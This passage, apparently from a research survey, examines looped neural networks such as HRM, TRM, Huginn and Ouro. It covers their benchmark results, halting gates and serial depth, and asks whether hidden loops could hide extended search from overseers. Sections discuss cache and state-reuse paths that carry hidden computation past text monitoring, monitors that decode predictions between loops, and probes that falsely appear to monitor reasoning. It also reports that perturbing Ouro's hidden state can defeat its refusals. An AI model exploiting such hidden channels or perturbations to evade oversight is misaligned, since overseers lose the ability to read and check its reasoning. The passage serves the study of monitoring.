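A full run of TRM passes through 672 layers in sequence. In training, the gradient flows through all seven updates in the last of the three rounds, so TRM doesn't need HRM's shortcut of assuming a fixed point. Of the changes tested on Sudoku, this made the largest difference, raising the share of puzzles solved from 56.5% to 87.4%. A four-layer version solved only 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits when trained on a thousand examples. TRM's halting rule estimates the probability that the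 current answer is correct.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Three language models from 2025 that reason in text, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. They had no special training for these puzzles, so the one-pass transformer, which was trained on the same data as HRM, is a more informative comparison. On Sudoku it improved with more layers but not with wider ones, as one would expect if the puzzles need a long chain of steps. Even with 3.8 million training puzzles, the eight-layer version solved 16.9%, while HRM was close to perfect.

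On ARC-AGI, the small models did well for their size but never had the top score. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a system built around the language model Grok-4 at 79.6% on the first version of the benchmark and 29.4% on the second. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards. It reported that the best entry in that year's main contest scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

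### What ARC Prize's tests found

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified HRM scores of 32% and 2% on hidden tasks from the two versions of ARC-AGI. When the testers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure, the score fell by only about 5 points, so the hierarchy contributes little. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found the same on Sudoku, where a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM.

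Refinement from one segment to the next mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one segment to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with more segments, and running more at test time added comparatively little. A model trained with up to 16 segments but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. On these tasks, deep supervision mostly improved the answer the network gives after its first segment.

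HRM never receives an ARC task's example pairs together. Its input is one grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. During training, it learns which transformation each code stands for from the example pairs of the same tasks on which testers later score it. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those tasks alone, it still reached 31%, compared with the 41% its developers had claimed. TRM depends on the codes too. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, a 2025 analysis of the public model, found that TRM's accuracy dropped to zero when a blank or random code replaced the correct one, and that voting over 1,000 samples accounted for 10.75 points of its score.

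So gradient descent on the network's weights does most of the search for the rule during training. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base optimizer does this searching, rather than an inner optimizer. The ARC scores are therefore poor evidence that these networks search while they run. Sudoku is a better test because its rules never change and the network has to solve each new grid itself.

### Searching, guessing or refining

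Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer after each step to see how it changed. In mazes, HRM seemed to explore several routes at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, they thought the changes resembled depth-first search, in which a solver follows one line of guesses and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. They did not claim to have identified the algorithm.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) argue that HRM mostly guesses. Averaged over many Sudokus, its error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. During the level stretch, the hidden state often sits near a false fixed point, a stable state that decodes to a wrong answer. When Ren and Liu started the network closer to the correct fixed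 point, it got there in one or two segments.

Ren and Liu also found that HRM could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles it often reached the solution and then overwrote it, keeping a stable answer only about 75% of the time. This instability breaks the assumption behind HRM's training shortcut. They blame the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles removed the failures.

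If HRM is guessing, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, ran HRM on them, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the partly solved puzzles to the training data and pooling votes from ten saved copies of the network raised it to 96.9%. The halting rule here evaluates whole answers, which researchers never found any part of the Sokoban network doing. But people designed the rule and the software around it, and the rule only accepts or rejects an answer without guiding the next attempt.

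Rodrigues and Kang instead describe the process as iterative refinement that takes the puzzle's constraints into account. In their tests, HRM and two other looped models corrected more and more Sudoku cells over 16 steps, while a one-pass transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. Erasing the high-level state did more damage at later steps, as if that state held a solution that was building up. But in mazes, most of the route was in place after the first update.

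These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Rodrigues and Kang's curves average hundreds of puzzles. Sudden jumps at different steps would average out to a smooth improvement, as they did for Ren and Liu. On the hardest Sudokus, the evidence from individual puzzles fits Ren and Liu's description better. HRM improves the grid quickly at first, then gets stuck, with no reliable way to detect a dead end and backtrack.

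### What the network minimizes

A network that gets stuck this way behaves like an optimizer in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes things worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Ren and Liu suggest what HRM might be minimizing. For every row, column and box, they count how many extra times each digit appears:

E = Σ max(0, count − 1)

A row with three 5s adds 2 to E, and E is zero only for a legal grid. In one example they mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum of E. Along the straight line from that point to the correct solution, E rose slightly and then fell to zero. They add that it would be premature to say HRM runs an optimization algorithm on E.

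Rodrigues and Kang found that simple probes could detect rule violations from HRM's hidden states with about 90% accuracy, but erasing the directions the probes used hurt performance no more than erasing random ones. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, editing the directions that probes had found changed the agent's route. So HRM's states contain information about conflicts, but nobody has shown that the network uses it in this form, and the objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires is still missing.

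Even if HRM does minimize E, it does so only for the current grid. It starts every puzzle from the same initial state and carries nothing over to the next. In the regression models, the examples in the prompt determine the error to be reduced, so a new prompt gives the same network a different target. A goal that stayed the same across inputs could lead a system to choose an output for its effect on later events. Nothing in these networks' training favored such a goal, since the loss on each answer depended only on whether that answer was right.

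That follows from the tasks and the training, not from the loops. A network could use the same loops just as well to pursue a lasting goal if different training gave it one. A network's inner objective can also differ from its training loss and still concern only the task. HRM, for example, was trained to match the solution. An inner objective of reducing conflicts would differ from that, because a grid with few conflicts can still have many wrong cells.

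## Huginn: a language model whose depth is chosen at run time

The looped networks that solve Sudokus have at most 27 million parameters and train on one kind of puzzle at a time. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied looping to general text. Its model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific writing and code. Huginn predicts the next token like any other language model, but whoever runs it decides how many times each token goes through its middle layers.

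### How Huginn works

Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the text x into a set of vectors e. Four core layers then run r times and update a hidden state s on each loop. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this three-part layout as its general definition of a looped language model, which is an ordinary transformer when it has only one loop.

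The core receives e again on every loop, and a learned matrix combines it with the current state. Geiping and colleagues explain this by analogy with gradient descent, where every step needs the data as well as the current guess.

During training, the software draws a random number of loops for each small batch of text. The number averages about 32, but most draws are lower and a few are much higher. The closing layers therefore learn to read states from many different stages of the computation. Computing the gradient through every loop would require keeping them all in memory, so Geiping and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through only the last eight loops and treats the state before them as fixed. Memory use then stays the same however many loops the software draws.

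The first two attempts at the full training run failed. In one, the hidden states for all the tokens became identical. In the other, the model learned early on to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. The third attempt, with different normalization and a lower learning rate, worked.

### Scores as the number of loops rises

The tests below are multiple-choice, and guessing scores about 25%. ARC is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts.

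| Loops | Layers in sequence | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 93.5% |

Recall stops improving after about 16 loops, while harder questions benefit from more. The last row may exaggerate this. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the reported score rises from 49% at 16 loops to 65% at 32, but Geiping and colleagues write that the score is near its peak after 8. Perhaps they scored the rows differently, since the paper uses length-adjusted accuracy only where it is available.

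More loops also helped Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even when it wrote out its reasoning. Under a lenient check of the final answer, it solved none of the problems with 1 loop and 42% with 32.

The useful number of loops also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge without worked examples, gains stopped at 8 to 12 loops. With one example they continued to about 20, and with 25 to 50 examples to about 32. Going from 32 to 64 loops made no measurable difference on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers.

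Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that passes through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens each, the twin solved 2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 10%. This shows that the loops help, but not that looping beats adding ordinary layers, because Huginn used far more computation per token. Huginn's one-loop scores barely changed between 180 billion tokens and the end of training, which is better evidence that the learning went into the loops.

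Huginn is still a weak model. It roughly matches OLMo-7B, an early open model twice its size, and falls well behind that model's successor, which solves 66% of GSM8K. Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### The exit test

Huginn has no learned halting rule. To let it stop early, Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before. When the KL divergence between the two fell below 0.0005, the software stopped looping and sampled a token. This method needed no extra training and did not measurably change the MT-Bench score.

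The model took about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops depends on more than how much calculation a question needs. The test also checks only whether the prediction has stopped changing, so a state stuck on a wrong answer, like those Ren and Liu found in HRM, would pass.

### The depth of a looped model

Huginn's vectors have 5,280 entries, and it trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. The approximate formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives each of its layers a depth of 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81. The whole model has a depth of 648 with one loop, 10,692 with 32 and 21,060 with 64. These figures leave out some small extra steps in the core. At 32 loops, this small model is about as deep as the 120-layer example in the Gemma 3 section, which had a depth of 10,680. At 52 loops, its depth passes 17,000, which is greater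 than that of any open-weight model that reasons in text.

In a larger looped model with the width and text length of the 120-layer example, a block of 60 layers has a depth of 60 × 89 = 5,340. Running the block twice gives 10,680, the same as 120 ordinary layers, and running it 20 times gives 106,800. If the depth of ordinary models keeps doubling every three to four years, they would take a decade or more to become ten times as deep.

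Looping arguably changes little. With a cap of two passes, the 60-layer block does no more serial computation than an ordinary 120-layer network, and it has fewer distinct weights.

But the cap is a software setting, as in the Universal Transformer, so the same weights can run at a depth of 10,680 or 106,800. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking mainly the greatest depth a developer uses in practice, and add that it would also be informative to know the greatest depth at which the model still runs affordably and well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

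Raising the cap also slows generation and uses more memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop adds the time of another pass through the shared layers to every token. The standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop, so a model with 32 loops needs 32 times as much cache for its core as a model with one.

### When hidden work carries over to the next token

Geiping and colleagues' method for saving that memory weakens the second premise, that beyond the bound only text passes from one step of generation to the next. In the ordinary cache, a token on its fifth loop reads what earlier tokens stored on their fifth loop, so hidden information can move to a later token but not to an earlier loop. The memory-saving version keeps only a fixed number of entries and overwrites the oldest. With 16 entries, the seventeenth loop's entry replaces the first's. The next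 token, on its first loop, then reads what the previous token computed on its seventeenth.

A hidden path can now pass through 16 loops at one token, return to the first loop at the next token and repeat. Each token adds 64 layers to the path, so after a thousand tokens its depth is about 5.2 million by the same formula. Sheffield and colleagues note that this variant's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Huginn's MT-Bench score did not measurably fall with only four entries.

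Huginn can also start each token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which saves one or two loops. This creates another hidden path of the same kind, though it may carry little information. When Geiping and colleagues started the same token from several random states, the model followed similar trajectories to the same final state. If the starting state doesn't affect the final one, reusing an old state only reduces the number of loops. The shared cache can still carry information, because its keys and values come from earlier tokens and are part of the input to each loop.

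Huginn was never trained with either option, and nobody has shown that it uses them to carry reasoning from one token to the next. But either can be switched on without changing the model's weights, so checking only the loop cap would miss them.

### Adding loops to a finished model

If a loop is only a software setting, a user might try to add one to an ordinary model. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on several finished models. Repeating a block of middle layers usually made the models worse. It worked better to treat each block's update as one large step along a path and replace it with several smaller steps. The paper's best highlighted gains are modest, such as 2.6 percentage points on a harder version of MMLU for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The method refines a computation the model already does, so even a larger gain would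 be weak evidence that a finished model can use loops to search further.

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested this approach on the larger Qwen3-8B. Repeating 9 of its 36 layers increased the compute per token by about 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder mathematics test, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Sukthanker and Cameron also added loops to three Qwen3.5 models during brief further training, and compared each with a copy trained the same way without loops. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, improved from 44.2% to 48.3%. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not improve, although their benchmark scores left room for improvement. Sukthanker and Cameron note that every successful conversion of an ordinary model into a looped one has used tens of billions of training tokens, while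 they used at most half a billion. A user can raise the nominal depth of a finished model at will, but making that depth useful therefore takes a substantial training run.

### What loops make possible in theory

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues set the weights of a looped transformer by hand to make it work as a simple computer. Its input contains a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions, and its hidden state includes a program counter that marks the current instruction. On each loop, the network looks up that instruction, copies the numbers it needs into the scratchpad, carries out the instruction and updates the counter. The program can run for as many steps as the network has loops.

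*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) describes writing a chain of thought as a loop in which each pass adds one token. A looped model can instead update many "latent thoughts" at once, and the paper proves that it can simulate a chain of thought if it masks its updates appropriately. In principle, hidden loops could therefore replace the written steps of a long argument, which removes the reason to expect a long search to appear in text.

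Neither construction shows what training would produce, but there is some evidence from small models. According to Sukthanker and Cameron's review of earlier work, a model with k layers looped L times nearly matches an ordinary model of k × L layers on artificial reasoning tasks when both are trained from scratch. The looped models predict text worse than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation.

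Huginn's arithmetic shows how far training can fall short of a hand-built program. With 32 loops, it reliably added two numbers of up to four or five digits, but it could rarely add four or five single-digit numbers. A program of the kind Giannou and colleagues built could add the numbers one at a time, keeping a running total. Huginn needed more than 16 loops to solve sums of two- or three-digit numbers consistently, though more loops did not always raise its accuracy. Geiping and colleagues had not trained it specifically for arithmetic, so these results may understate what such a model could learn.

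### Whether the state settles

The third premise, that open-ended optimization takes more serial steps than the bound allows, looks weak for a model that can loop 10,000 times. But looping gets a model no further once its state reaches a fixed point s*:

R(e, s*) = s*

*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes when a looped model approaches such a point. Suppose that, near s*, each loop shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor L, which is less than one. Then after r loops

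distance to s* ≤ Lʳ × starting distance

If L is 0.8, less than a thousandth of the distance remains after 32 loops, so a million more loops could barely move the state. The paper cautions that a trained transformer does not necessarily have this property.

Huginn's core starts from noise and receives the text on every loop. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which uses the same arrangement, explains that this pushes the core towards a fixed point that depends on the input, rather than towards learning a routine tied to a particular number of loops.

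Measurements mostly agree that the hidden state settles as the model loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its hidden state changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that level. Different tokens settled after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The number of loops a token needed was only weakly correlated with its position in the text (0.14). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped models often reach a cycle in which each layer has its own fixed point. The state still changes from layer to layer within a loop, but it returns to the same value at each layer on the next loop, and the attention patterns also settle.

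When Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's states in a few dimensions, the states for many tokens converged, but some traced orbits, including those for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. Others drifted steadily in one direction, and they suggest that the model could use this drift to count loops. These are a handful of plotted examples, and nobody has tested what the patterns do. An orbit that repeats exactly would add no new computation after its first round, because the same state and input always lead to the same next state. A steady drift could support a longer procedure, since the state keeps changing.

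Convergence limits how long a search can last, but it doesn't rule out a search. In the regression example from the previous section, the network approaches the correct answer by gradient descent, and that answer is a fixed point. A settled state may therefore mean that a search finished, that it got stuck, or that no search took place.

The evidence counts against open-ended search in Huginn, because such a search would have to keep making progress as the loops increase. On the tests where Geiping and colleagues located a plateau, Huginn's scores level off by about 32 loops, which is close to the average in training. *MoDr*, a paper that modifies Huginn, argues that Huginn's single chain of loops is poorly suited to tasks that require exploring alternatives, and adds several branches for the model to choose between. The plateau comes from what Huginn learned, so another looped model could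 level off later, and researchers are trying to make extra loops more useful.

### Reading the answer between loops

Huginn's closing layers can turn the state after any loop into next-token probabilities, which show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) used this to study why the leading answer to a multiple-choice question often stays the same while its score keeps changing. They studied Huginn with 32 loops and Ouro, a looped model that runs four.

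Suppose that after eight loops, answer A leads B by 2 points and C by 5. By the last loop, B has gained half a point on A, and C has gained 2. The largest gain equals A's smallest lead, so a test that compares only those two numbers can't guarantee that A will win. A still wins, because C gained the most but started too far behind, and B gained too little to catch up. All the scores can also rise together without changing their order.

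Luo and Yu compared a test that ignores such shared movement with one that also tracks which answers gained on others. On average, the more detailed test detected that the final answer was secure about 7 to 10 loops earlier, a saving of 22% to 30% of Huginn's total loops. Some of Huginn's later computation therefore changes the probabilities of the answers without changing which answer is most probable. Under the exit test of Geiping and colleagues, Huginn would keep looping in such cases, because that test reacts to any change in the probabilities.

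These results come from 32 questions on each of two benchmarks. The method also needs the scores from the final loop, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a running model. An answer that stays the same until the end may still be wrong.

Decoding between loops could help overseers see that a model changed its answer halfway through, which the final text would not show. But it gives only the model's provisional next token, not the considerations behind it, and a state can hold a great deal that does not affect the next token. The states between loops also count as opaque under the Redwood rule, since pre-training did not teach the model to produce readable text there. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model that reasons in hidden states is harder to oversee than one that writes its reasoning down. They offer their plots of Huginn's states as initial evidence that researchers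 can interpret some of what happens there.

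## Ouro: a looped language model with a learned exit gate

Huginn has no learned halting rule, so whoever runs it has to choose the number of loops or add a stopping test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped models trained with an exit gate that estimates after every loop whether a token should stop. Researchers from ByteDance and several universities released Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many tokens as Huginn.

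### The exit gate

Ouro loops its whole stack of layers, M, with no separate opening and closing layers:

h₀ = emb(x)

hₜ = M(hₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to 4

prediction after loop t = softmax(lmhead(hₜ))

Here emb turns the text x into vectors, and lmhead turns a state into a score for every possible next token. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one 48, so with a maximum of four loops, a token passes through up to 96 or 192 layers in sequence. The text enters only once, as the starting state, whereas Huginn's core receives it again on every loop.

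The gate is a single linear layer that reads the state after each loop:

λₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

λₜ works as in PonderNet, so the probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. Instead of drawing at random, Ouro adds up the probabilities and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q, which the operator chooses.

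Suppose the gate gives a token the invented values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on its first three loops. The probabilities of stopping at loops 1 to 4 are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, and the running totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.84 and 1. With q at 0.5, the token stops after two loops. With q at 0.9, it runs all four, although the distribution's average is only 2.36 loops.

### Training the model and the gate

In the first stage, the model and the gate train together. The loss for each token is

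loss = Σ pₜ × (prediction loss at loop t) − β × H(p)

H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all loops are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues explain that without this term, the model would end up always stopping at the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss and improve further, which shifts still more probability to them. Rewarding entropy has the same effect as PonderNet's penalty for departing from a prior, except that the prior here is uniform and so doesn't favour stopping early.

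The cap was originally eight loops. Training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the cap to four after three trillion tokens. They then made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller one.

The second stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate, using the marginal benefit of each loop:

Iₜ = max(0, loss at loop t−1 − loss at loop t)

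wₜ = σ(50 × (Iₜ − 0.005))

Training pushes the gate's probability of continuing, 1 − λₜ, towards the target wₜ. If a loop lowers the loss by 0.1, wₜ is 0.99. Zhu and colleagues describe the target as near zero when a loop brings no improvement, but their formula gives 0.44. A gate that matched its targets perfectly would therefore give a token at most a 56% chance of stopping after the second or third loop, even if neither loop had improved the prediction. The target also measures improvement one loop at a time, so a token whose prediction stalls on the second loop and improves on the third gets a signal to stop too early.

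### Scores by number of loops

The Thinking models in the table are versions of Ouro that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to write out their reasoning, so they use both hidden loops and a chain of thought. OlympiadBench and AIME consist of competition problems.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2025, 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
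| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.3% | 24.3% |

Ouro's scores improve most with the second loop and fall once it runs for more loops than it did in training. Huginn, which was trained with a random number of loops, has scores that level off instead.

With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter base model scores 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters. The looped model saves more on parameters than on computation. The two models also had different training data.

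Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out where the benefit comes from. Small models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but looping helped them combine what they knew. In one task, models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing out intermediate steps. A three-layer model looped four times reached 92.2% accuracy, while an ordinary 12-layer model reached 34.8%. Both apply 12 layers in sequence, so looping made the available depth easier to use without raising the bound on sequential computation. That bound can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will learn to do in one pass.

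By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, the larger Ouro model has a depth of 14,784 with four loops and a 65,536-token text. That is within the range of open-weight models that reason in text. With eight loops, the model would be well outside that range, but it would also perform worse.

### Whether exit gates save computation

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of stopping early on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 64% after the first stage of training and 66% after the second. Based on the scores in the table, running half the questions for two loops and half for three would give about 63.6%, so most of the gate's advantage came from the second stage. Stopping when the hidden state barely changed scored within one or two points of the second-stage gate.

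The released software saves none of this computation. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that the software runs every loop for every token and then uses the gate to choose which loop's state to read.

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, tested how much compute a gate could save if the software did stop early. They trained looped models of four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using at most eight loops. They trained their baseline without a gate and with a random number of loops, so they could run it at any fixed number. They measured quality in bits per byte, where lower is better.

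Some of their gated models trained on a weighted average of the states from all loops, similar to ACT. Others had every loop's prediction scored separately, as in PonderNet and Ouro. These are the results for models with 370 million parameters:

| Training | Loops the gate predicts | Loops an average token runs | Loops a batch of 32 texts runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the average of all states | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
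| On every loop separately | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The models in the first row save almost no compute. They stop only when the exit probabilities add up to 90%, so a token with more than 10% of its probability on the last loop runs all eight, even if its average number of loops is low. Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because training never scored predictions made from a single loop's state. When Wu and colleagues made these models predict from the last state alone, the predictions got worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the difference between their smallest and largest models.

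Scoring every loop fixed that problem, but only with a strong penalty on late stopping. With a weak penalty, the gate favoured late loops. Its probabilities also weighted each loop's loss, so the early loops learned little. With the strong penalty and a threshold of 30%, the model beat the baseline by about 0.02 bits per byte at the same average number of loops.

When Wu and colleagues shuffled the chosen loop counts among tokens in the 140-million-parameter model, it kept three-fifths of its lead over the baseline, so most of the lead did not come from identifying the tokens that needed more work. The lead shrank to about a third when they retrained the baseline on runs with fewer loops. The gated model also did no better than a model trained always to run three loops.

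Batching reduces the savings further. A server usually generates many texts at once, and each batch must loop until its last token stops. With 32 texts in a batch, the advantage over the baseline fell to between zero and 0.003 bits per byte, depending on model size. Wu and colleagues also tested the larger Ouro at a threshold that preserved its quality. Individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, but batches of 32 tokens skipped only about one percent.

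Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, also trace the problem to the gate deciding both when the model stops and how much training each loop receives. They trained small models, with four layers and up to six loops, on arithmetic expressions. In some models they replaced the gate's weights with fixed ones, so that each loop's share of the loss was the same for every input. Simple stopping tests on those models, such as how confident the current prediction was, often matched or beat learned gates. Fitting new gates to already trained models suggested that the problem came mainly from the states that joint training produced, and less from the gates being too simple.

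Popescu and colleagues tested the released Ouro models on six benchmarks and found the built-in gate competitive but not always the best. They measured running times and report that stopping earlier gives practical savings, a more favourable conclusion than Wu and colleagues reached for batches. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several calls to outside software, they also report a better trade-off between accuracy and computation with Ouro's gate. That paper measures computation as the average number of loops per token, a measure that Wu and colleagues consider misleading.

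Pagadala's tests explain some of the disagreement. He compared the smaller Ouro's gate with a probe trained to predict whether later loops would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. He registered the main comparison in advance and ran it once, on 8,517 held-out questions. Each method could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the data used to choose its threshold. When a statistical upper estimate of the loss also had to stay within that limit, the probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-loop budget than the gate. Without that requirement, the gate saved 2.2 points more than the probe.

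The probe had no demonstrable advantage over an untrained test of how much the predictions changed between loops. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the probe stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy, while Ouro's gate stayed within the limit. Whether one halting method appears better therefore depends on how researchers set the thresholds and whether they test on new kinds of question.

### When a token's prediction stops changing

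*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) studied eight looped models, including four versions of Ouro, by decoding a prediction after every loop and recording when the top prediction stopped changing. In Ouro and two other models, the prediction had settled after the first loop for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. Huginn was slower, with 33% of tokens settled after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

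The Ouro models ran for six loops in this test. Their gates signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top-ranked token had stopped changing, so with the normal cap of four loops they would rarely end the looping early in such cases. The later loops mostly raised the probability of the token that already ranked first.

The later loops are still useful. With one loop per token, the larger Thinking model solved 2% of the AIME problems, and with three it solved about half. A written solution can be thousands of tokens long, so if even a tenth of them change after the first loop, it will differ in hundreds of places. Olszowiec and colleagues found that on the first loop, no model attended more than average to a sentence in the prompt that stated the answer. Over the next two loops, the smaller base Ouro's attention to that sentence increased sixteenfold.

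They also measured how well each loop predicted the words of the prompt. The base Ouro models did best on the third or fourth loop, while the Thinking versions usually did best on the first or second and then got worse. Predicting the prompt doesn't test problem-solving, which is why the Thinking models could get worse at it while their competition scores rose.

The models did not work longer on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the number of times the leading token changed rose or fell by less than 0.08 per token. By contrast, harder expressions needed later loops in the small arithmetic models of Popescu and colleagues. This may be because those models had to give the answer immediately, while a model that writes out its working can spread a hard problem over many easy tokens.

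Ouro's gate can end a run early but cannot extend it past the cap, and running the model past the cap usually makes its performance worse. The gate therefore has little effect on the first premise, that a pass holds a bounded number of serial steps. An overseer still has to assume that any token may use the full cap, and most tokens come close to it when Ouro runs at full quality.

### Monitoring the loops

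Ouro's training scored the prediction after every loop, so these predictions are a more reliable guide to the model's state than the usual attempts to decode an ordinary transformer's middle layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an early loop's prediction as a draft, screening it for harmful content, and releasing it only if the last loop confirms it, but they do not test this scheme.

The Ouro paper also claims that the model's hidden steps are more faithful than a written chain of thought, meaning that they produce the answer instead of justifying one the model had already chosen. As evidence, it reports a test in which the smaller model judged whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing. The model's answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs, which shows that later loops affect the outcome. But random yes-or-no answers would agree about half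 the time, so agreement this low may reflect a general shift towards "yes" or "no" more than reconsideration of each pair. Decoding an answer also doesn't reveal the reasons for it.

Ouro's responses to 330 harmful requests became less harmful with more loops, even beyond the cap of four. Zhu and colleagues found that the model also got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. But its scores on ordinary benchmarks fall beyond four loops, so some of the later improvement could come from the model becoming less capable and giving less useful answers.

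Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether this behaviour survives disturbance by adding random noise to the state where it enters the loop. Ouro's answers held up until the noise was as large as the state. At twice that size, the model misread requests and no longer refused harmful ones reliably, and at four times, its text became incoherent. Huginn and the other models that receive the prompt again on every loop were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large as the state. Random noise seldom produced a harmful answer to a request the model would have refused, but an attacker could choose a disturbance much more carefully.

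Researchers might learn more from probes than from a decoded prediction, provided they check what the probes detect. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model by reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes achieved perfect scores on the state after every loop, but also on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input before any loop had run. The probes needed only information already in the input, though without the last two tests they would have looked like a successful monitor of hidden reasoning.

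### A cache shared between loops

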